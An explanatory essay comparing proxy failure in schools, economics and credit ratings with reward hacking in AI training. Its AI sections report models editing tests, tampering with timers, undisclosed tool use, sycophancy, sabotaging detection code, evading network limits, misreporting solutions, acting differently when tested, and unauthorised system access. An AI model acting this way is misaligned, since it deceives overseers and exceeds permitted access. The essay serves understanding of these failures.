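# Proxy capture in markets and institutions, compared with reward hacking in AI

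## Why measures fail when they become targets

Proxy capture occurs when an institution's rewards and decisions follow a proxy, a measurable stand-in for its goal, even where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Most institutions need proxies because their goals are slow or expensive to measure. An investor who cannot inspect every loan relies on a credit rating, and a government that wants children to learn relies on test scores. Once money or reputation depends on the proxy, people look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways don't advance the goal. Engineers who train AI systems face a similar problem called reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend and would not want.

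School testing is an example most people know firsthand. The goal is education, which is itself hard to define. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists a satisfying life, readiness for work, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship among the things people want from schools, and points out that these lie far in the future and often conflict. The proxy is a score on a standardised test. In economists' terms, the school district or government is the principal, the party that wants something done, and the teacher or school is the agent, the party it rewards for doing it. Officials cannot sit in on every lesson, so they reward what they can see. According to *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2019), nearly all American states issued report cards on their schools by the 2001–2002 school year; 18 attached explicit financial rewards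 to the results and 20 attached sanctions.

A teacher can raise test scores by teaching well, by gaming the test, or by tampering with the results. Gaming means raising the proxy, here the score, in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not they break a rule. Spending weeks on the format of the questions is an example. Tampering means falsifying the measurement itself, such as by changing pupils' wrong answers to right ones after the test.

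### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The problem got its two best-known names in the 1970s. The first, Goodhart's law, comes from a remark that Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a blog, Goodhart recalls that central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of that, but not why the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. Goodhart remarked that any regular pattern in the data "will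 tend to collapse" once the authorities rely on it to control something. He calls this a "throwaway line" based on only some limited observation.

According to the same account, authorities that have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The principal can therefore acquire an interest in the proxy too, a point that people who quote the law tend to leave out.

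Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, independently reached a similar view. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states that Campbell arguably has priority over Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's cases, from Texarkana, outside contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on each child's gain on a test, and they taught the answers to items on the final test.

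In Goodhart's version, officials can no longer infer from the number what they used to infer. Campbell's version adds harm to the activity being measured, as when teachers spend a lesson on leaked test answers instead of the subject. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is catchier than either original but also more absolute, since Goodhart described only a tendency and Campbell a pressure that grows with use.

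### Why a stronger incentive can do harm

Neither law specifies how much incentive is too much. Economists worked that out in the 1990s. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with a contemporary dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills in favour of the narrow basics on the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right under ordinary economic assumptions. George Baker published a related model in 1992, in which an imperfect measure leads workers to misdirect their effort, so the best incentive is weaker than standard theory would suggest.

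*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a version simple enough to work through by hand. A teacher chooses a vector of efforts a = (a₁, a₂), where a₁ is effort spent drilling for the test and a₂ is effort spent teaching for understanding. The goal is learning, which equals f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the amounts of learning each unit of effort produces. The test score is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the points each unit adds. The teacher receives a fixed salary plus a bonus of b per point. The teacher's disutility from effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit of the same effort is harder than the last.

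The teacher chooses the effort that maximizes the bonus minus the cost, which gives a = bg. A higher bonus rate therefore makes the teacher work harder but doesn't change the direction of the effort, which depends on the test. The surplus, which is the value of the learning minus the cost of the effort, is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² and is largest when b = f·g/|g|². The salary only affects how the district and the teacher divide the surplus.

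Suppose that f = (1, 3) and g = (3, 1), so teaching for understanding adds three times as much to learning as drill does, but drill adds three times as much to the score. The teacher then puts in 3b units of drill and b units of teaching for understanding. Learning is 6b and the cost of effort is 5b², so the surplus is 6b − 5b².

| Bonus rate b | Test score | Learning | Cost of effort | Surplus |
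|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 9.0 | 11.25 | −2.25 |

A small bonus helps because even drill teaches something, and the first hours of extra work are little burden to the teacher. Each increase in b adds the same amount of learning, 6 per unit of b, while the burden of the extra effort grows at a rate of 10b. The two rates are equal at b = 0.6, where the surplus peaks at 1.8. The surplus falls to zero at b = 1.2, and above that the district would do better to pay no bonus. The score keeps rising as b increases, so officials who look only at scores would see a programme that keeps improving.

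If the district could pay for learning itself, the teacher would choose effort (1, 3), which gives learning of 10, a cost of 5 and a surplus of 5. The pupils would score 6 on the test. Drilled pupils get the same score at the best bonus rate, but their learning is 3.6, so two classrooms with equal scores can differ in learning by nearly a factor of three.

The gap between 1.8 and 5 depends only on the angle between f and g. The cosine of that angle is 0.6 here, and the best available surplus is the ideal surplus times the square of the cosine, or 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. Changing the bonus rate can't recover the rest, but a better test would.

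Learning never falls in the table, but past 0.6 the extra learning is not worth the teacher's extra effort. Over-optimisation in the strict sense, where further gains in the proxy lower the goal, can occur when tasks compete for the teacher's limited attention, as they do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. With the same weights, a teacher who has ten hours and spends them all on understanding produces learning of 30 and a score of 10. Spending them all on drill produces learning of 10 and a score of 30. Each hour moved from understanding to drill adds two points to the score and takes two from learning. If the teacher would have done a decent job on a plain salary, a bonus based on the score can only move hours towards drill. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore find that a fixed wage, with no link to measured performance, can be the best contract even when a good measure of part of the job exists.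 They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the tasks that are hard to measure to another.

Older incentive theory dealt with a different problem, luck. If the teacher dislikes risk and chance affects the results, the best bonus rate in the standard model is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the teacher's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance due to chance, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes harder. The best bonus rate is therefore lower when the test is noisier. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) combines the two problems by describing any performance measure in terms of its distortion and risk.

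Distortion is the easier of the two to miss, because a distorted measure can track the goal very well. An essay in Education Next on Holmstrom's work describes a hypothetical case in which every school responds to a new high-stakes test with three weeks of test preparation. Because every school does the same, differences in scores still closely match differences in true achievement, and a statistician would call the test valid, even though every pupil has lost three weeks to test preparation. Gibbons concludes more generally that a measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions, and that its correlation with the goal is a poor guide to whether it does.

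### Four ways for a measure and a goal to part

The model assumes that everyone knows the weights and that the weights don't change. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which the link between a measure and its goal can fail.

The regressional form can occur without any bad behaviour. A score is part quality and part luck, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects good luck. If true differences between schools and pure chance contribute equally to the spread of scores, the best estimate for a school scoring 20 points above average is that its quality is only 10 points above average. A district that gives the school a prize will probably see its score drop the next year, even though nobody cheated and the teaching has not changed. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* argues that test-based measures are less reliable than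 most people recognise, and that many reasonable-looking systems "perform in perverse ways" as a result. Averaging several years of scores shrinks the effect, but Manheim and Garrabrant consider it impossible to remove entirely because any inexact measure produces it.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A school test has a similar limit. Forty questions at grade level may separate weak pupils from average ones well enough, but a selective school that admits only pupils with perfect marks cannot use the scores to tell which of them know more.

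In the causal case, the principal's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, partly because some children are good at taking tests. Once a teacher has trained the whole class in test-taking, everyone has that skill, so it no longer explains who does well on both tests, and a result on the first probably predicts the second less well than before. The pupils may be no worse off, but anyone who still relies on the old relationship will make mistakes, and more training of the same kind may help less and less.

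In adversarial failure, an agent with different aims reacts to the measure. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for the number of questions asked. Pupils then ask questions that waste the class's time. High-school students who know that colleges look at grades can sign up for easier courses. The teacher with the eraser is another example.

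Distinguishing the mechanisms matters because they need different remedies. More data reduces the effect of luck, and harder questions improve measurement at the top of the scale, but neither stops a teacher from altering the answer sheets.

### Cheating in Chicago and learning across the states

Most tampering stays hidden, so its frequency is hard to estimate. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated it from Chicago public school records. These included every answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 8 on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000, and Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms where two odd things happened together.

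Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that a teacher had altered pupils' answers. The first was a temporary jump in scores. Altered answers don't improve what pupils know, so the class should show a large gain that year and then a very small gain or a fall the next. To measure this pattern, they ranked each class's gain against all others in the same subject, grade and year, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and added the square of this year's rank to the square of one minus next year's. The second sign was suspicious answer patterns, such as blocks of identical responses to consecutive questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The two signs are almost unrelated in classrooms where cheating is unlikely, but strongly related where it is likely. Jacob and Levitt used this difference to estimate how common cheating was without choosing an arbitrary cut-off.

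Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The figure is a minimum because the method detects altered answer forms and would probably miss a teacher who allowed extra time. It also missed many moderate cases when Jacob and Levitt altered answers themselves to test it. The most persuasive support for their estimate came when they worked with the district to retest some of the classrooms under conditions that ruled out interference by the teacher. Scores fell sharply in the suspect classrooms but held up in the others.

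The pattern over time fits the incentive explanation. New leadership in 1996 made the tests matter much more, above all for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in those with average or better pupils. It was also less common where it was harder to do, as in mixed-grade rooms with two different exams at once, and where teachers had less to gain, as in classes with many pupils whose scores did not count in the official results. The method flagged only a small minority of classrooms. Tampering leaves traces, but legal ways of raising scores may well be a larger part of the problem. Earlier studies that Jacob and Levitt cite had found teachers shifting time away from untested subjects and schools placing more children in special education. Koretz (2002), in *Limitations in the Use of Achievement Tests as Measures of Educators' Productivity*, concludes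 that simple test-based accountability can produce "seriously inflated scores". Drilled skills can also be narrow. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that pupils whose test reversed the order in which they had practised did 35 to 50 percentile points worse.

Even if scores were inflated, pupils may have learned more under accountability than they would have without it. Researchers could test this after Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act in 2001. The law required every state to test elementary pupils each year, rate schools on the results and intervene in schools that did not improve enough. Some states already had such systems, so the law changed little for them. In a 2011 study, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (the same Jacob as in Chicago) compared those states with the states that had no such system before the law, to see whether scores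 in the newly covered states rose further above their earlier trend.

Dee and Jacob's study is useful because it doesn't rely on the state exams that determined schools' fortunes. It uses the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples pupils across the country and carries no reward or penalty for a school. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. There was some sign of gains in eighth-grade mathematics, mainly among weaker pupils, and none in fourth-grade reading. The comparison assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have kept to their earlier trends, and a mathematics test cannot measure any learning lost in the hours that schools took from history or art. Still, a gain of that size on a test that no teacher had a reason to drill for is hard to attribute to gaming, so the target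 served part of its goal.

The federal test served as an independent check, a measurement that the agent isn't rewarded for and cannot easily influence. Comparing results on the two tests gives a rough estimate of how much of a gain is real. If scores on a state's own exam rose by 0.6 standard deviations and scores on the federal test by 0.2, about a third of the improvement would have carried over. Derek Neal, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposes using separate tests from the start, one set to track what pupils know and another to reward their teachers, because it is hard to use a single test for both. This works only as long as nobody is rewarded for scores on the first set.

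There is also a case for letting people teach to the test. Lazear (2005), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares announcing what a test will cover with telling drivers where the police are, which makes them slow down there, and perhaps only there. Lazear concludes that the announcement is better for pupils who find learning hard, because they will at least learn that much, but that it is better to play the test down for pupils who learn easily. Manheim's advice on design includes keeping parts of a measure secret, choosing them at random, using several measures at once and settling the exact formula only afterwards. However, people tend to distrust a measure they cannot see, and may have reason to think it unfair.

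### Whether one mechanism explains all of it

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, they paid for tails instead, at one cent each. Tailless rats soon appeared around the city, and some residents began farming rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the population surged. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* with this story and argue that the same mechanism, which they call proxy failure, is at work in markets, living organisms and machine learning.

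John and colleagues explain the failure in three steps. A system that pursues a goal by regulating others will typically use a proxy for that goal. Feedback on the proxy creates pressure for it to diverge from the goal. It then does diverge, unless something in the system limits this pressure. The regulated "agents" need not be people, or even active. They only need more than one way of producing the proxy, and feedback that favours whatever produces more of it. For example, a peahen that chooses mates by their display favours males with a good display, some of which may have little else to offer. Because this can happen without anyone intending it, they think words like "gaming" are misleading outside human affairs.

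*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) describes a computer model in which competitors differ in how closely their working practices are aimed at the proxy. In each round, some of the losers drop out and are replaced by copies of the winners with small random changes. In schools, this would mean that low scorers close and new schools imitate the survivors. Practices drift towards the proxy even if nobody sets out to game it. As in the teacher's contract, the effect on the goal depends on the angle between proxy and goal. A practice devoted wholly to the proxy still does the goal some good if the angle is below 90 degrees, but does harm if it is above 90. The drift stops short of total corruption, and how far it goes depends on how much the proxy reveals about the goal and how strongly people want to do their jobs well for their own sake. These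 results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the last one gives some reason to think that professional conscience can limit the drift.

An obvious objection is that these cases share only a vocabulary. The French administration could say that it wanted fewer rats, but a peahen has no stated aim, and observers who supply the goal themselves can find a proxy failing it almost anywhere. John and colleagues reply that biologists routinely and usefully describe animals as if they pursued fitness, without implying that the animals are aware of it. That seems fair for the peahen, because a biologist can count surviving offspring without reference to the father's tail. It is less convincing for a whole economy, where they list prosperity and wellbeing as the goal, profit and GDP as the proxy, and the market as the regulator. People disagree about what wellbeing is, and John and colleagues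 accept that such goals are hard to define.

Manheim and Garrabrant's categories raise a different doubt about whether a single mechanism explains these failures. On the first test, luck makes the top-scoring school look better than it is, before any pressure has changed how anyone teaches. Selection on a noisy score fully explains this failure of the proxy. The single mechanism fits best where feedback is repeated and agents can vary what they do, which covers most markets and most AI training.

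The third step of the argument also limits what the thesis can predict. The thesis fits both Chicago, where the pressure led to cheating, and the mathematics gains under No Child Left Behind, where something held the pressure back. Predicting the outcome requires knowing what opposes the pressure and how strongly. John and colleagues come close to saying this when they suggest that a persistent proxy failure may be a sign of slack in the opposing pressures. In Chicago the slack was easy to locate, since the teachers whose standing depended on the answer sheets had access to them.

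## Reward hacking in AI training

AI developers train models through the kind of repeated feedback on a proxy that John and colleagues describe. A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many responses, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The process then repeats with the adjusted model. If responses that exploit a flaw in the scoring get higher rewards than honest ones, the algorithm will make them more common, whether or not the model wants a high score.

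The simplest source of reward is a written rule, such as points in a video game. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite a system that learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. For coding tasks, developers often run the model's program against a suite of tests and reward it for passing. Neither method works well for a request such as "explain this contract to me", so developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model gives each response a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are their scores, so a response that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The score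 is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for the quality of the response.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained model's probabilities. Let J(π) be the reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

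Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the goal. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or leaves it. A higher proxy score means at least one more of those two rooms is clean, which gains the owner at least one point, and leaving the kitchen dirty loses at most one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

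Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Another policy tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads, which averages ½ on both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and halves the true value.

The general reason is that a reward function amounts to a direction in the space of possible behaviour, because average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the goal point in different directions, a policy that can randomise freely can make some small change in behaviour that raises one reward and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or if one of the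 two rewards is constant. Any angle above zero between the proxy and the goal therefore makes hacking possible, whereas in the teacher's contract the loss depended on the angle between the test and learning.

This standard is strict because one harmful swap fails it, however unlikely training is to find that swap. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that any finite list of policies allows at least one useful unhackable pair. They still suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise. Their framework also covers tampering, where a system corrupts the sensor or file that produces its reward, as a special case.

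### The over-optimisation curve

The definition does not specify how much optimisation it takes before the goal suffers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons and then optimised against these proxies. Since the gold model could score any response, they could track the "true" reward as the proxy reward rose.

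In one method, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues described the resulting pressure by a distance d from the starting model, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a d of about 2.4. The true reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed the formula d(α − βd). The constant α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Larger reward models had a smaller β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

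| Distance d | Early benefit αd | Loss βd² | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 14.4 | −2.4 |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. The gain is gone by d = 10, and further optimisation leaves the model worse than it was at the start. These constants are illustrative. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, while Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, or a d of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula from data up to 1,000 responses per prompt, so the larger run tested it on data they had not used to choose it.

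Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and needed a much larger distance to produce the same effect. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

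Later work has confirmed that the gains run out, but the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model and varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their law, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Optimising further than the data can support adds no gain and risks a decline.

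More data increases the achievable gain only slowly. Under this law, the gain is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it would mean going from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion. In the main experiment, the law explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. Both teams also used a model in place of human judges, so their results leave out any gap between what people approve and what is good for them.

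### Disappointing scores and harmful ones

Heavy optimisation of a proxy can disappoint or do harm, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and study what happens to G among the options with the highest M. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, only half of any lead in M reflects a lead in G, on average, but a higher score still means a better option on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that higher scores still indicate better options when G and ξ are correlated, as long as G varies more than ξ.

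A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the very highest scores mostly reflect error. Suppose the quality of computer programs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader is accurate except for a bug that adds 10 points to one program in 10,000, regardless of quality. Programs that score above 2 have an average quality of 2.4. Above 4, most programs score that high because of the bug, and average quality drops to 1.0. Above 8, nearly all do, and average quality is below 0.1, about the same as for programs picked at random. A true heavy tail contains ever larger errors instead of a single bug, but selecting for high scores fails in the same way.

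The problem is worse if the largest errors fall on the worst options, which seems likely when a program exploits the grader without doing any real work. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which increasing M drives the goal to its minimum.

A high correlation between measure and goal offers little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-1,000 sampling is even more selective, keeping only the top 0.1 percent. Heavy-tailed errors are hard to detect in advance because ordinary data contain few extreme cases.

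### Coding models that beat the tests

Coding tests are vulnerable because a program that just returns the expected answers can get full marks. In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the model occasionally did this instead of writing a general solution. Sometimes it edited the tests to match its code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported more elaborate cases that June. On a task that rewarded faster code, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the timer. METR found reward hacking in about 30 percent of o3's runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in less than 1 percent on a broader set of software tasks. The rates probably differed because o3 could see the scoring code in the research-engineering tasks.

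Unclear instructions explain some apparent cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a test of "your ability to play chess" on a computer that also had a chess engine. The model used the engine in all 20 attempts and did not disclose this in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that asked the model to rely on its own reasoning, it did not use the engine in any of five attempts. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for o3's apparent cheating, because when METR asked that model ten times whether behaviour like its own matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

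### GPT-4o and the approval of users

The best-known failure in a deployed product came from rewarding approval. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In a post the following week, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

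The usual checks did not prevent the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial was a poor independent check because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers.

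### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves outside the task where it learned to do it. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding environments they knew were exploitable. One trick was to end the program early with a code that the test software reads as success. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways that nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with fictional malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12 percent of attempts.

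Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat conversations, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Changing the training prompt to describe the hacks as acceptable was more effective. The model still cheated on the tests, but most of the spread to other misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers had deliberately taught the model the hacks and chosen environments vulnerable to them, so the study shows that this spread can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It also suggests that the harm depends partly on what the cheating means in context, not just on the points gained.

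### Lower rates in 2026

Newer models cheat less on tests designed to catch them. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave models tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and counted how often they cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
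|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | None against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Do not cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | None against cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Do not cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction had little effect on the older model's cheating in coding tasks and seems to have increased it in interface tasks, but it substantially reduced the newer model's cheating in both. Shortcuts were much rarer in actual training. *Section 4a* of the same summary reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. That is still about 100 successes per million episodes, and the algorithm may reinforce each one if the shortcut earns a reward.

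By November, cheating rates had fallen further. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs on a benchmark of tempting shortcuts, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

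Some of this improvement may come from models recognising the tests. On one task, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader on an ordinary coding task and falsely described some of its solutions. The tests took only a few days, and peralice calls the results tentative. They are consistent with Anthropic's own audits of the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

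Audits before release can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It attributes them to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It hypothesises that updated training environments led to a decline in biased reasoning across its models.

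### What a comparison with institutions must match

A comparison of reward hacking and proxy capture has to account for who or what does the optimising. In AI training, an algorithm with no career to protect and no professional conscience optimises a reward that the developer chose. In a school, teachers do the optimising, and some of them will refuse to drill or cheat. The strength of the optimisation also matters, because a proxy can work well under mild selection and fail under strong selection. An AI developer can gauge that strength by counting the samples or measuring the distance from the starting model, but a school district has no comparable measure. Speed affects how much damage occurs before anyone can respond. GPT-4o's new behaviour reached the public and prompted a reversal within days, while Chicago's teachers got one set of test results a year.

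An optimiser can sacrifice anything its proxy leaves out. A model trained to pass a test suite can neglect whatever the tests do not check, and a model trained on thumbs-up ratings can neglect whether its advice is sound. When a proxy fails, someone must also be able and willing to change it. OpenAI could withdraw its update without asking anyone's permission, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the security incidents. Both companies gave something up, but neither needed the agreement of the model that had been earning the reward. In a market, the people who profit from a flawed measure may also have a say in whether to replace it.

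## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities also chose and paid the firms that graded them. A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and investors use it as a proxy for how safe a bond is. AAA is the highest grade, and each step down, such as from A to A-minus, is a notch. Bonds rated BBB-minus or better are investment grade, and traders call the rest junk. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, by some accounts issue about 98 percent of all ratings.

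### How issuers came to pay

John Moody began selling bond ratings to investors in 1909, in printed manuals. Regulators later adopted the ratings because they wanted to limit the risks banks took and needed a measure the banks could not set themselves. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers must hold. Capital is a firm's own money, which absorbs losses before its creditors do. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) cites a count of at least 44 SEC rules and forms that relied on ratings by June 2008.

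These rules made a high grade valuable apart from any information it carried. Under the international Basel rules, a bank needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, *The Economics of Structured Finance*, 2008). The same capital could support twice as many AAA securities.

In the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, the firms that sell the bonds, instead of investors. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share the rating manuals without paying, and issuers had good reason to pay because many investors could not buy an unrated bond. Under this issuer-pays model, the issuer chooses and pays the agency that rates its bonds. For ordinary company bonds, the danger that agencies would inflate ratings to keep customers seemed limited. An agency had thousands of customers, so losing one mattered little, while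 a reputation for lax grades would have hurt its whole business.

### Making AAA securities out of risky loans

Very few borrowers are safe enough for the top grade. Benmelech and Dlugosz count only five non-financial companies with AAA ratings in 2007. Banks met the demand for top-rated securities by pooling and tranching loans. They put many loans into a legally separate company, which sold claims, called tranches, on the repayments. The junior tranche absorbs the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only once the tranches below it have nothing left.

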